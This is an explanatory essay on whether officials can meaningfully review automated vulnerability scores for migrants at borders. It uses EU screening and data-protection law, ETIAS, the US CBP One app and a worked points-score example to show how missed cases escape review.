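# Human oversight of automated vulnerability assessment at borders, and why its effectiveness is hard to verify

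## What an automated vulnerability assessment decides, and where a person may review it

In border and asylum work, a vulnerability assessment is a judgement on whether an arriving person has needs, or exposure to harm, that entitle them to special treatment. The people concerned include children travelling without their parents, victims of trafficking or torture, pregnant women, and people who are disabled or seriously ill. The assessment can affect whether officials detain someone, how fast they process an asylum claim, where the person sleeps and whether a child gets a guardian. Officials have traditionally made it by observing and questioning the person and filling in a form. Some authorities now use software for parts of this work, or plan to. An assessment counts as automated when software produces a score, a recommendation or a flag that marks a person for special treatment or further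 examination, even if an official reviews the result afterwards. Much of the argument about such tools is over whether an official must review the result in every case, and how anybody could establish that the review does any good.

### Who is vulnerable, and what follows from it

European law contains a wide notion of vulnerability and a narrow one. The wide one comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *M.S.S. v Belgium and Greece* (2011) that all asylum seekers belong to a vulnerable group because of their situation, their journey and what they have probably lived through before it. Under that ruling alone, there would be little to assess, since every asylum seeker would qualify. But the Court has also used the narrow notion, which singles out people within the group. In *Tarakhel v Switzerland* (2014) it wrote of the "extreme vulnerability" of children, and in *O.M.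 v Hungary* (2016) it stressed the position of a gay man from Iran whom Hungary had detained.

The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA) describes these cases and the narrower notion of vulnerability in EU legislation in *Operational Standards and Indicators on Vulnerability-related Aspects in the Asylum Procedure* (2025). The 2024 Reception Conditions Directive names minors, disabled and elderly people, pregnant women, lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans and intersex people, single parents with minor children, victims of trafficking, people with serious illnesses or mental disorders, and survivors of torture, rape or other serious violence. The 2024 Asylum Procedure Regulation has a shorter list of indicators, such as age, gender, disability and serious illness.

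Neither list is exhaustive. As EUAA explains, a person outside every category may have special needs, while a person in one may complete the procedure without help. Vulnerability can also change over time. Member states must therefore assess each applicant's needs individually, using the categories as a prompt. This complicates automation, because needs are harder to encode in software than categories. EUAA also acknowledges that the legislation leaves states considerable discretion in how they identify vulnerable people, so treatment differs between countries.

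A person found to be vulnerable should receive timely support in adequate facilities during the first days after arrival. An unaccompanied child should have a representative or, until one is in place, someone trained in child welfare. This person must be independent of the officials running the procedure and should normally look after no more than thirty children at once. Later, the finding affects the person's housing and care ("special reception needs") and how their asylum case is conducted ("special procedural guarantees"). Under the Asylum Procedure Regulation, an authority that cannot give an applicant the necessary support inside an accelerated or border procedure must not use that procedure for them.

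A vulnerability finding can matter most in decisions about detention. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the International Detention Coalition, a network of non-governmental organisations, wrote a paper questionnaire, the Vulnerability Screening Tool, to inform these decisions. UNHCR links the tool's interview to referral into community-based placement, open reception centres or alternatives to detention. The questionnaire structures the interviewer's judgement but involves no arithmetic. The interviewer finishes by recommending a low, medium or high level of intervention, according to *Situations of vulnerability requiring particular attention*, the Refugee Council of Australia's summary of the tool.

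### The ordinary process

Since 12 June 2026, the EU's Screening Regulation (*Regulation 2024/1356*, 2024) has required a common first step for many arrivals. It covers people who cross the external border without authorisation, people whom rescuers bring ashore, and people who ask for protection at a crossing point without meeting the entry conditions. Officials must finish the screening within seven days, or three if they find the person already inside the country. They must carry out health, vulnerability, identity and security checks and register biometric data, then fill in a form and refer the person to an asylum or return procedure.

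The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) assigns the vulnerability check to "specialised personnel of the screening authorities trained for that purpose". They look for signs that a person might be stateless, vulnerable, a victim of torture or other inhuman treatment, or in need of special arrangements. Non-governmental organisations and medical staff may assist, and child protection and anti-trafficking authorities take part where appropriate. *EU Pact on Migration and Asylum*, a guide from the EU's border agency, Frontex, describes the check as "a short, structured assessment" and leaves the final assessment to national authorities in the procedure that follows. *Analysis of the Screening Regulation* (2024), from PICUM, a network of organisations that work with undocumented migrants, highlights a recital under which all authorities, not only the specialists, should report any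 vulnerability they observe.

The person being assessed already has a way to correct the form. Before officials pass it on, the person may point out errors, and the officials must record the objection. This probably works better for correcting a misspelt name than for disclosing a rape that nobody asked about. The deadline also matters for review, because when it passes, the screening ends and the person moves on, even if some checks are unfinished.

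Much of the practical detail was still open less than four months before the start date. Statewatch's *Screening as the first step of the asylum procedure* (2026) reproduces a Council paper from February 2026 in which member states had to answer how they would conduct the vulnerability check and who would do it. Frontex has since assembled a screening toolbox that includes a vulnerability checklist, and has worked with member states on trials on a Mediterranean island and at the eastern land border.

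An older tool shows more clearly what such a questionnaire involves. In January 2016 the asylum agency EUAA, then called the European Asylum Support Office, announced a web-based tool for identifying people with special needs, in *EASO launches tool for identification of persons with special needs (IPSN Tool)*. An official reads the file, listens to the applicant and marks the indicators that seem to apply. The tool then highlights the matching categories, suggests support for each stage of the procedure and produces a report to which the official can add notes. If the official marks the indicators for a girl who arrived with her family and has undergone genital mutilation, the tool highlights the categories for accompanied minors and for people who have suffered serious violence. EUAA insists that the purpose is not to assign applicants to categories, and that the tool cannot replace training.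 The agency also admits that the tool has gaps. For example, people who cannot read need help with the procedure but have no category of their own.

Speed is a constant worry even without automation. EUAA reports that Slovenian officials tried out a faster screening tool at the Logatec reception centre after noticing that many applicants left reception centres before staff could attend to their needs. In Romania, a European Commission pilot improved identification by setting standard procedures, beginning at the preliminary interview. A Romanian refugee organisation agreed that identification had improved but wanted staff to be better trained to recognise less visible vulnerabilities. The Romanian result suggests that a clear routine can provide part of what people hope to gain from software.

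### Danger to a person and danger from a person

The same screening includes a security check on whether the person might pose a threat. Officials search European, Interpol and national databases for alerts, convictions and earlier refusals. Judging the danger a person is thought to present (crime, absconding, overstaying) is called risk assessment. Risk and vulnerability assessments draw on different evidence, and their errors have different consequences. If an official wrongly marks a traveller as dangerous, that traveller may lose their freedom, whereas wrongly marking someone as vulnerable usually takes up some of the authority's staff time or a place in a better facility.

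In practice, assessments of vulnerability and risk overlap. The health check identifies people who need care and people who might endanger public health. The vulnerability finding and any database hit go on the same form, although officials black out the hit on the applicant's copy. A person can be both vulnerable and a potential risk, such as a trafficking victim convicted of an offence her traffickers forced her to commit. The US detention tool also records special vulnerabilities alongside danger and flight risk.

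Frontex also carries out what it calls vulnerability assessments, which examine whether a member state has the staff, equipment and plans to manage its stretch of the external border. They do not assess individual travellers. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) mentions them among the agency's uses of border data.

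### Three kinds of software, and one arrival

The simplest software, such as the asylum agency's tool, applies fixed rules. When an official ticks an indicator, the program shows the corresponding category. Because the official makes all the observations and the program only looks up the category, anyone can trace a result back to the indicators the official ticked.

In a points score, each item on the questionnaire carries a number of points, called its weight. The program adds up the weights of the items that the official ticks and flags the person if the total reaches a threshold. In symbols, the score is S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the program flags the person if S ≥ t, where wᵢ is the weight of item i, xᵢ is 1 if the official ticks that item and 0 otherwise, and t is the threshold. People choose the weights and the threshold before anyone arrives.

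In a hypothetical case, a nineteen-year-old woman arrives alone at a border where the vulnerability score has a threshold of four. She is pregnant. She owes money for the journey to a man who has threatened her and is sitting a few metres away in the same hall. The official who interviews her is courteous, works through an interpreter and has eleven minutes.

| Item | Points | What the official records | What is true |
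|---|---|---|---|
| Under 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Travelling alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Owes money for the journey | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pregnant | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Violence or threats on the way | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Serious illness or disability | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | 7 |

The program adds her points correctly, compares the total of three with the threshold of four, and raises no flag. She goes into the ordinary queue because she said no to two questions that she could not safely answer in that room. An official who rechecked the sum would find no error. Only someone who spoke to her alone, or who had a nurse's note, could discover the other four points. A reviewer who has only the program's inputs can check the arithmetic and the rules but not the facts, which is perhaps the most important thing about such a score for human oversight.

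In a trained model, an algorithm sets the weights instead of a person. Developers give it past cases with known answers, and it finds which combinations of features go with a positive answer. *Migration through Machine Learning Lens* (2019), a research demonstration, applies this method to 200 migrants, of whom 17 counted as vulnerable, which in this exercise meant that they had suffered physical abuse. The best-known figures come from one algorithm, a support vector machine, which flagged 28 people, including 14 of the 17 vulnerable migrants and 14 who were not vulnerable. The researchers had tuned the model to miss as few vulnerable people as possible and accepted that this would produce more false flags. They acknowledge that the data is a simple rule-based set, so the figures illustrate the method but don't measure how well a model would perform at a real border.

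The woman of nineteen is a missed case, a vulnerable person whom the assessment does not identify, and so are the three people whom the trained model did not flag. Suppose the authority lowers the threshold to three to catch cases like hers. The assessment now flags her, but it also flags a healthy student of twenty who travelled alone and borrowed the fare from an uncle who is in no hurry to be repaid. The student is a false flag, a person flagged as vulnerable who is not. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and no setting removes both as long as people like these two have the same score.

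An override is an official's decision that departs from the software's recommendation. If the threshold is still four and an official refers the woman for support despite her three points, after reading a nurse's note about her pregnancy, the official has made a good override. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An official showing this bias reads the same note, sees "no flag" on the screen, assumes the system has taken the pregnancy into account, and moves to the next file. If the authority then detains the woman or refuses her a safeguard she is entitled to, the outcome is a wrongful rejection. Wrongful rejections can also have causes other than a missed case, for example when an official sees a flag and disregards it.

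### How review goes missing

Individual review means that an official with the power to change the result examines one person's assessment. It is most clearly absent when there is no reviewer, as when the program scores the woman at three, her record moves to the ordinary queue, and no one checks whether three was right. The official who interviewed her collected her answers but did not examine the result. An authority that cites the interview as proof of human involvement confuses these two tasks.

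One-sided review is harder to notice because officials do check some outputs, but only of one kind. Electronic passport gates at airports are a clear example, though they check identity rather than vulnerability. The gate compares the traveller with the passport, and Yang and colleagues note that border officials make a manual check if the biometric recognition fails. A genuine traveller whom the machine fails to recognise can therefore expect help from an official within a minute or two, but an impostor whom it wrongly accepts passes through without that check.

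The same arrangement has worse consequences in vulnerability assessment. If officials reviewed only the 28 people whom the 2019 model flagged, they might clear all 14 false flags and reasonably believe they were improving on the model's results. But the three missed cases would be among the other 172 people, whom nobody would review, so checking the flagged files more carefully would not help them. There is a case for working this way when staff are scarce, since 28 files take far less time to review than 200, but it protects the authority's resources much better than it protects the people the model misses.

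Nominal review exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. Review may be nominal simply because an official must confirm every result, has ninety seconds for each, sees the total without the items behind it, or needs a superior's consent to depart from it. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency gave a similar warning about high-risk AI, writing that the people overseeing a system may over-rely on its outputs or miss its mistakes, and that other safeguards are needed alongside them (FRA, 2025). From outside, nominal review looks the same as genuine review because both leave a name and a date on the page. A law that requires a human decision-maker can produce either.

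### How much is automated at all

For the asylum decision itself, the best available evidence suggests that human review is not often missing. In *Automating Immigration and Asylum*, Ozkul (2023) mapped the use of new technologies by migration authorities across Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. She found caseworkers involved in every practice she examined, though to varying degrees and with varying knowledge of the whole process. In a *Q&A* with Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news site, she said the asylum decision is "not automated in any way in any country". Her project covered Europe, so the statement may not apply elsewhere.

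In the countries Ozkul studied, officials, not computers, decide asylum claims. Software is used earlier or separately from the decision, to produce evidence or sort people. According to EuroMeSCo (2025), a research network on Euro-Mediterranean policy, the German asylum office has used a program since 2017 to recognise Arabic dialects as an indication of where an applicant comes from, and added Dari, Farsi and Pashto in 2022. Several countries extract data from applicants' phones to test their accounts of identity and route. Norway has used an algorithm to allocate people to reception centres. Ozkul notes that an automated report cannot by itself be a reason for refusal, but warns that it can sway a decision-maker who trusts it too much.

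These earlier steps are the most likely to get little individual review. They look preparatory, and the law may treat them that way. FRA has pointed out that organisations can use a "filter" in the EU's AI Act to exclude systems for simple or preparatory tasks from the high-risk class, although an inaccurate result from such a system can still affect someone's rights. A vulnerability assessment is preparatory in this sense. It determines which queue a person joins and what help they have while they wait, but it does not refuse anyone asylum. The official who later rules on the claim may have no reason to revisit the assessment.

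Very few documented tools, however, assess vulnerability itself. None of the uses in Ozkul's summary does. Yang and colleagues, in a working draft based largely on a literature review, sort automated systems at EU borders into biometric identification, risk assessment and border monitoring, with lie and emotion detectors, which are being tested, as a fourth type. They have no category for vulnerability assessment. That leaves a few dissimilar tools. The asylum agency's tool applies fixed rules to an official's observations, the US detention tool covers vulnerability as one part of a wider assessment, and facial age estimation in the United Kingdom is relevant to only one category of vulnerability, childhood.

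Closer parallels exist away from the border, though neither of the two systems described here decides anything about detention or asylum. The UK's benefits department, the DWP, uses software to scan the letters it receives for signs that the writer may need support over matters such as suicide, self-harm or drugs. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, letters with no such signs go to a second program, which labels them by subject, such as a change of address. In Jordan, aid agencies have for years relied partly on a Vulnerability Assessment Framework to compare refugee households when they distribute help, according to an April 2026 opinion piece in Undark.

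Examples may be scarce because authorities have automated little of this work, or because they have automated some of it without publishing the fact. It is hard to tell which. Ozkul found it impossible to measure how far states use each technology because so many details are not public, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Both surveys also predate June 2026, when officials across most of the EU began giving large numbers of arrivals the same kind of short, structured vulnerability check. A checklist like this could quickly be turned into a points score with a spreadsheet.

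## The authorities' case for automating with little individual review

An authority that turned its vulnerability checklist into a points score would then have to decide whether to pay officials to check the results. Interior ministries and border agencies have a serious case for checking few of them, and two systems show how this works in practice. ETIAS, the European Union's planned travel authorisation, assesses the risk a traveller poses, not the traveller's vulnerability. For about four months in 2023, the US border agency used a phone app, CBP One, to give appointments to people who declared themselves vulnerable.

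### Numbers, deadlines and inconsistent officers

US officials expected about 11,000 people a day to try to cross the border from Mexico without authorisation once pandemic restrictions ended in May 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), a brief defending how US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used the app, cites that estimate. CBP was planning for 1,250 appointments a day. In Europe, officials face a legal deadline as well as high numbers, with at most seven days for the whole screening. If officials must also re-examine every result, they will most likely have less time to interview the next person in the queue.

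In its supporting statement for the app's data collection, officially titled *Collection of Advance Information from Certain Undocumented Individuals on the Land Border*, CBP argued that the app would save officers time. Officers at the ports had been spending much of each inspection typing in names, addresses and family details. With the app, applicants entered these themselves and officers only verified them. CBP estimated that 500,000 people a year would register and that each would need twelve minutes, for a total of 100,000 hours a year. Officers can't have saved all of that time, because they still had to check the entries. *CBP One Application* (2023), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports the faster processing as CBP's claim. Critics such as Forti (2024), in *Addressing Algorithmic Errors in Data-Driven Border Control Procedures*, concede that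 AI could have the benefit of analyzing asylum applications faster. CBP also argued on humanitarian grounds that shorter inspections mean less time in custody, and that people who can get an appointment have less reason to risk their lives crossing between the ports.

Software also applies the same rule to everyone, which officers often do not. From 2016, officers at US ports limited how many people without papers could come in, a practice known as metering, and a 2018 memorandum let regional directors decide when to use it. A federal court later ruled that turning asylum seekers back this way was unlawful. When asylum seekers sued again in 2023, seven of the nine who sought to represent the group complained about officers at two ports near San Diego, and none complained about ports under the Nogales and Laredo field offices. The Department of Justice argued that this pattern was evidence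 against a borderwide policy of turning people away. If the department was right, some officers were disregarding a written instruction that applied along the whole border. A ministry could fairly cite their conduct as a reason to leave fewer decisions to the officer on duty.

The argument is much weaker on vulnerability itself. To show that software would do better than an officer working alone, an authority would need to know how many vulnerable people officers miss, and measured rates are very hard to find. CBP's privacy assessment of the app (2023) gives none. Experience in Slovenia and Romania suggests that ordinary screening misses vulnerable people, but doesn't show how many. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Britain, where social workers later reassess some of the people whose age border officers have judged.

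The missing rate matters because a tool can be an improvement without being very good. Suppose that officers alone find 50 of every 100 vulnerable arrivals and that software would find 70. Twenty more people would then get help even if no official looked at a score. Anyone who wants every case reviewed would have to explain why officers who missed 50 people should be good at spotting the 30 that the software missed. This is probably the authorities' best argument, but until somebody measures both rates, a ministry that relies on it is assuming that the software finds more vulnerable people than officers do.

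### Triage as something less than a decision

A ministry can agree that officials must make the decisions about people and still argue that sorting people into queues is not one. A missing vulnerability flag is not a refusal of asylum, and another official will see the person later, with more information and time, and can correct the mistake. The EU's screening follows this pattern. On this view, reviewing cases at the sorting stage would duplicate that later work and make everyone wait longer, including vulnerable people.

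The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, drew the same distinction when it opened the app to individuals. DHS (2023) stressed that an appointment guaranteed nothing and that an officer would decide each case at the port after inspecting the person. The app only arranged that meeting, and few people would demand that an official approve every appointment in a scheduling system.

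The argument holds if an official later sees everyone and waiting does no serious harm. Someone who joins the slower queue at a reception centre with a nurse on site may lose little. But if the authority detains someone because the automated assessment did not flag them as vulnerable, they have already spent time in detention when an official opens their file, and someone who never gets an appointment never sees an official.

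A more cautious version of the argument is that software may approve applications on its own, but an official must make any decision that would leave the applicant worse off, such as a refusal. Where most applicants are approved, this saves most of the labour, and a person still hears the case of everyone who stands to lose.

### ETIAS: automatic approval, human refusal

ETIAS is built on this principle. It will cover travellers who need no visa for short stays in thirty European countries. They will fill in an online form and pay €20. The system will then compare their answers with risk indicators and with EU databases, which, according to the *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026), include those on visas, alerts, entries and exits, and criminal records. Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, the system automatically approves an application that matches nothing and sends any other to an official.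 Most applicants should have an answer within minutes, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*, but those whose files need a manual check may wait longer.

Under this design, an official can catch a false match but not a missed one, as two hypothetical applicants show. The first, a retired teacher, has the same name and date of birth as a man who is the subject of an alert. The system finds a match, and an official compares the two records, sees that they belong to different people, and approves the application after some delay. The second applicant is the subject of an alert, but a clerk misspelt his name when entering it. The system finds no match and approves him, and no official reads his application. Both cases are plausible, since Forti lists spelling errors and mistakes in converting names to the Latin alphabet among the long-standing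 defects of EU border databases.

An official can therefore correct errors that would hurt the traveller, but not those that might endanger the public. This is reasonable for a travel permit, because nearly all applicants are harmless and a border guard still checks them on arrival and can refuse them entry. The state accepts a small risk so that officials don't have to read a great many innocent applications.

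Nobody can yet say how well it works, because ETIAS has not started and there are no figures on how many applications go to an official or how often the official rejects the match. The planned launch has moved from November 2023 to 2024, then 2025, then the last quarter of 2026. In February 2026 the *ETIAS Info Pack* still listed "ETIAS will start in 2027" among the media's common mistakes. Six months later, Euronews published *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026). In *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, the British consumer organisation Which? reported that the European Commission had not set a new date. By mid-November, Narcity found that the official site was not accepting applications, although the Czech and Polish embassies in Canada expected a start in 2027. The EU has promised to announce the date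 several months ahead and had not done so by then, which rules out a launch in December 2026.

### The same design with the outcomes reversed

An authority could easily copy the ETIAS arrangement to assess vulnerability. The software would compare each arrival's answers with a list of indicators, then send anyone it flagged to a specialist and everyone else to the ordinary procedure. The consequences for the person would be reversed, however, because a flag in ETIAS can lead to a refusal, while here it would lead to specialist attention.

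| | ETIAS (risk) | Vulnerability assessment on the same plan |
|---|---|---|
| No flag | The traveller gets the permit; no official looks | The person gets no special support and may face detention; no official looks |
| Flag | An official examines the file before any refusal | An official examines the file before granting support |
| Error that no official sees | A dangerous traveller gets a permit | A vulnerable person goes without protection |
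| Who bears that error | The public | The person assessed |

Reviewing only flagged cases protects applicants under ETIAS, where a flag counts against them. In a vulnerability assessment, a flag helps the person, so the people who lose out are those who aren't flagged. Reviewing only flagged cases would therefore do nothing for the nineteen-year-old woman.

ETIAS protects people by requiring an official to review a case before anyone loses anything. In vulnerability assessment, the people who could miss out on support are those the software doesn't flag, so the same rule would require officials to review them. They are usually the larger group, as they were in the 2019 demonstration, so reviewing them removes most of the saving that made automation attractive. An authority could keep the saving by letting software grant support automatically and allowing only officials to withhold it, but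 it would then have to pay for support for every false flag.

A ministry might reply that its other staff will notice vulnerable people the software misses, and EU law encourages all of them to report signs of vulnerability. This helps with a broken leg or a late-stage pregnancy, but less with trafficking or torture, which an official busy with other work can't see.

### CBP One: vulnerability by appointment

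The US government app CBP One is the closest real case. From March 2020, public health orders known as Title 42 allowed US officials to bypass the usual immigration process and stop or expel most people who arrived without papers. Officers could make exceptions for humanitarian and other reasons. According to the National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group, non-governmental organisations and lawyers used the app before 2023 to request exceptions for vulnerable people. Before making a request, someone outside the government had presumably heard the person's story and thought it worth putting forward.

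On 12 January 2023, DHS began letting people of any nationality in central and northern Mexico use the app to apply for appointments at eight ports of entry. Applying was free, and DHS pointed out that people did not need an organisation to do it for them. The change was arguably fairer, because someone who knew no lawyer and had found no charity would have had little chance under the earlier arrangement.

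The app listed seven criteria, which CBP set out in the privacy assessment: physical or mental illness, disability, pregnancy, lack of safe housing in Mexico, age under 21, age over 70, and having suffered threats or harm in Mexico. Users had to attest that they believed they met the criteria, or that a spouse or child travelling with them did. They then entered their details, supplied a photograph and picked a port and a time. CBP released appointments every morning, first come, first served. In the supporting statement, it acknowledged that each day's supply was generally gone within five minutes.

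The automation was therefore very simple. Anyone who attested to meeting the criteria could compete for an appointment, and a great many people stranded in Mexican border towns could truthfully do so. After that, success depended on how quickly they could complete the booking. The app did not estimate how vulnerable anyone was or put the most urgent cases first. The nineteen-year-old woman might even have preferred the app to her eleven-minute interview, since she could declare her pregnancy and the threats without saying them aloud in a crowded hall. But the app would have given her no priority over a healthy twenty-year-old with a newer phone.

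Speed depended on things that vulnerable people were likely to lack. CBP recorded complaints from people with older phones or poor Wi-Fi, who could not finish before the appointments ran out. The Congressional Research Service reported that people without a smartphone also had trouble, as did those in shelters with weak connections, and that the app at first offered only English and Spanish. The app reportedly rejected photographs of darker-skinned applicants and of some young children. Its location function placed some people close to the border inside the United States and shut them out. Families also had to find enough places for everyone at once. The Los Angeles Times (2023) described a possible remedy of releasing 40 appointments every 30 seconds instead of 20 every 15. Lack of safe housing was one of the seven criteria that entitled a person to seek an appointment, but it probably also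 made an appointment harder to get.

Officers reviewed cases individually, but only at the port. They took a new photograph to compare with the one in the system, verified the applicant's details, and decided on the exception after considering all the information available. Applicants had to be ready to support their claims. This review could expose a man who had invented an illness, but it could not help a sick woman who had no appointment because her phone froze at the wrong moment, since no officer had her case. CBP's privacy assessment does not report how many claims officers rejected, which would have been easy to count, or how many people met the criteria but never obtained an appointment.

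### The government's reply, and the end of the app

CBP changed the app in response to criticism. It added Haitian Creole, let families share one profile and improved the location function. From 10 May 2023, users could request an appointment once a day at any time, instead of competing within the same few minutes. An algorithm allocated the places, and those who received one had 23 hours to confirm it. These worthwhile corrections came from complaints about the system as a whole, and an officer reviewing single cases at the port could hardly have found the faults.

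But the change, which made the queue fairer, coincided with the end of Title 42, when CBP also stopped requiring people to meet vulnerability criteria to join the queue. CBP said it would now process everyone at the ports "regardless of vulnerability". It did not explain in the assessment how the algorithm chose between requests. For planning, CBP assumed 15 million requests a year and 456,250 confirmed appointments, which meant about one request in 33 would succeed, but it warned that the estimates were very uncertain.

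Under a rule that took effect in May 2023, most people who travelled through another country and arrived without an appointment were also presumed ineligible for asylum. They could overcome the presumption by proving that a language barrier, illiteracy, a significant technical failure or another serious obstacle had kept them from using the app. By writing these exceptions, the government accepted that the app would exclude some people.

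The organisations Al Otro Lado and Haitian Bridge Alliance sued with individual asylum seekers, alleging that officers were turning back people without appointments. One plaintiff, identified as Luisa Doe, said she got error messages for days in June 2023, then went to the San Ysidro port, where officers told her she needed an appointment. Her account appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The vulnerability criteria were no longer in use when this happened, so her account is evidence about access through an app, not about how well the criteria worked.

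The government denied that it turned anyone away for lack of an appointment. The Department of Justice pointed to CBP's written policy and to the many people without appointments whom officers regularly processed. It argued that appointments let each port match arrivals to its staff and space, allowed security checks in advance and spared people long, unpredictable waits. It said an order to inspect everyone on arrival would be impossible to obey and would probably reduce the total number of people CBP could process. On fairness, an official told the Los Angeles Times that the app was "transparent and publicly accessible".

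Much of this is persuasive. Ports have limited capacity, and any way of rationing it leaves some people waiting. A published procedure is easier to challenge than a decision that depends on an officer's mood. But during the months when the exception was meant for vulnerable people, the government could show that the queue was orderly, not that the most vulnerable were near the front.

The courts did not settle the question either. On 13 October 2023, the judge refused a preliminary injunction, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Al Otro Lado v. Mayorkas*. Newsday reported that he considered himself effectively bound by Supreme Court precedent. In 2024 he allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether the alleged policy existed.

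The American Immigration Council's *CBP One* (2025) records that the app remained the main way for asylum seekers to enter at the ports until the end of the Biden administration. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office, his administration shut down the scheduling function and cancelled existing appointments. The people who held them had been through the triage but never had the meeting with an officer that was supposed to follow.

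## The case for requiring a person to review each assessment, and what the law demands

The people who lost their CBP One appointments in January 2025 had described their troubles in a phone app, and no officer had heard them. People who want an official to review every vulnerability assessment would object to that even if the app had ranked everyone correctly, because they care about what a state owes a person before deciding how to treat them, as well as about mistakes. European law has turned some of these obligations into duties, but most of those duties apply only when a machine's output counts against someone, so they fit vulnerability assessment badly.

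### Dignity, a hearing and reasons

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011) that an authority applying a rule to a person must attend to that person's own view of the matter, which it need not do when dealing with a dangerous animal or a derelict building. Software that adds two points for a pregnancy can reach the right total without anyone attending to the pregnant woman. On this view, she has a complaint even if the total is correct, and showing that the software is accurate would not resolve it.

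The European Commission made a similar argument in 1990, when it first proposed an EU-wide limit on automated decisions. It wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and it worried about institutions that judge a person by their "data shadow". Two years later it added that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and in effect leave the decision to the computer. This tendency, known as automation bias, was thus one of the original reasons for restricting automated decisions, and it is now also a standard objection to relying on human review.

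A more practical reason for the right to be heard is that people know things their files do not contain. The nineteen-year-old woman, for example, knows about the man in the hall. In *M.M. v Minister for Justice, Equality and Law Reform* (2012), an Irish asylum case, the EU's Court of Justice held that people must be able to make their views known in any procedure that may end in a measure against them, and that the authority must consider what they submit. But a missing flag does not look like a measure against anyone. Nobody tells the woman that she scored three, so she has no chance to argue that the score should have been seven.

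A person cannot contest a result without knowing what produced it. A points score may explain this rather well, since "three points, threshold four" is clearer than an officer's impression that someone seemed fine. A trained model is harder to explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the Court held that the organisation must explain in intelligible terms which of the person's data it used and how, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

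An opponent could accept the right to be heard and still doubt that reviewing each assessment secures it. An official who reads a file for ninety seconds has not listened to the person it describes, and some people would rather tell a screen about a rape than tell a uniformed stranger. These objections apply to review of the paperwork alone, but they are much weaker if the reviewer can speak to the person or consult a nurse. The right to be heard is probably the best argument for individual review because it explains why the reviewer needs more than the program's inputs.

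### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A border authority would normally rely on the last exception. So the GDPR does not rule out fully automated vulnerability assessment, provided a legislature authorises it and protects the people concerned.

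Under the recitals, which explain the regulation but are not binding by themselves, safeguards should include a way to obtain human intervention and an explanation of the decision, and solely automated decisions of this kind should not concern children. The restriction on decisions about children poses a problem for any program intended to find children among the arrivals.

Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health or sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Most of the information a vulnerability questionnaire collects is of this kind. Consent would be a weak legal basis, because a person held in a screening centre is hardly free to refuse.

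Whether the article applies still depends on the word "solely". If the word is read literally, a single click by an official takes a decision outside the article. The EU's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. They wrote that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under that test, a decision that receives only nominal review is still solely automated, but it is difficult to prove that a review was nominal.

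The Screening Regulation may be a more direct obstacle than the GDPR to fully automating vulnerability checks at EU borders. It assigns the checks to trained, specialised personnel, and a program alone probably could not satisfy that wording. However, the regulation does not specify how much weight those personnel may give to a program's output.

### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

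The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, neither the bank nor the company that produced the score would have to answer to the person for the result. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

The ruling weakens the argument that triage is not a decision. An asylum office might say that its software only suggests who needs help and that a caseworker decides. If caseworkers nearly always follow the suggestion, the office is in much the same position as SCHUFA. The case concerned private lending, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to a vulnerability score. But the wording of Article 22 applies to public authorities too.

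It would be harder to apply to a missed case. In the loan case, the woman knew that the bank had turned her down and whom to ask. Someone who isn't flagged goes to the ordinary queue, and would first have to discover that a program had scored them. They could then argue that they missed an exemption from the border procedure because they weren't flagged, which looks significant enough for Article 22. They would also need evidence of how often officials depart from the score, which probably only the authority has.

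### Passenger data: five out of six

The Court went further in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. The case concerned airline passenger data, which EU countries use to assess the risk a traveller poses, not the traveller's vulnerability. Airlines send booking details to a police unit, whose software compares them with databases and with criteria meant to pick out terrorists and serious criminals. The EU directive that governs the system requires an official to review every positive match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system, and the Court upheld it by interpreting the directive narrowly, in a way that relies heavily on this review.

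The Court thought the review so important because the automated processing was often wrong. According to the European Commission's own material, officials found that at least five out of every six people it identified in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

This is among the strongest pieces of evidence in favour of individual review. Those officials were clearly not approving whatever the software produced. They could also check its results, because an official can look up a booking that matches a wanted person's name. However, the figure rests on the officials' own conclusions and does not show whether they sometimes cleared the wrong person. It also does not cover dangerous passengers whom the software failed to match, because officials review only the matches, as in ETIAS.

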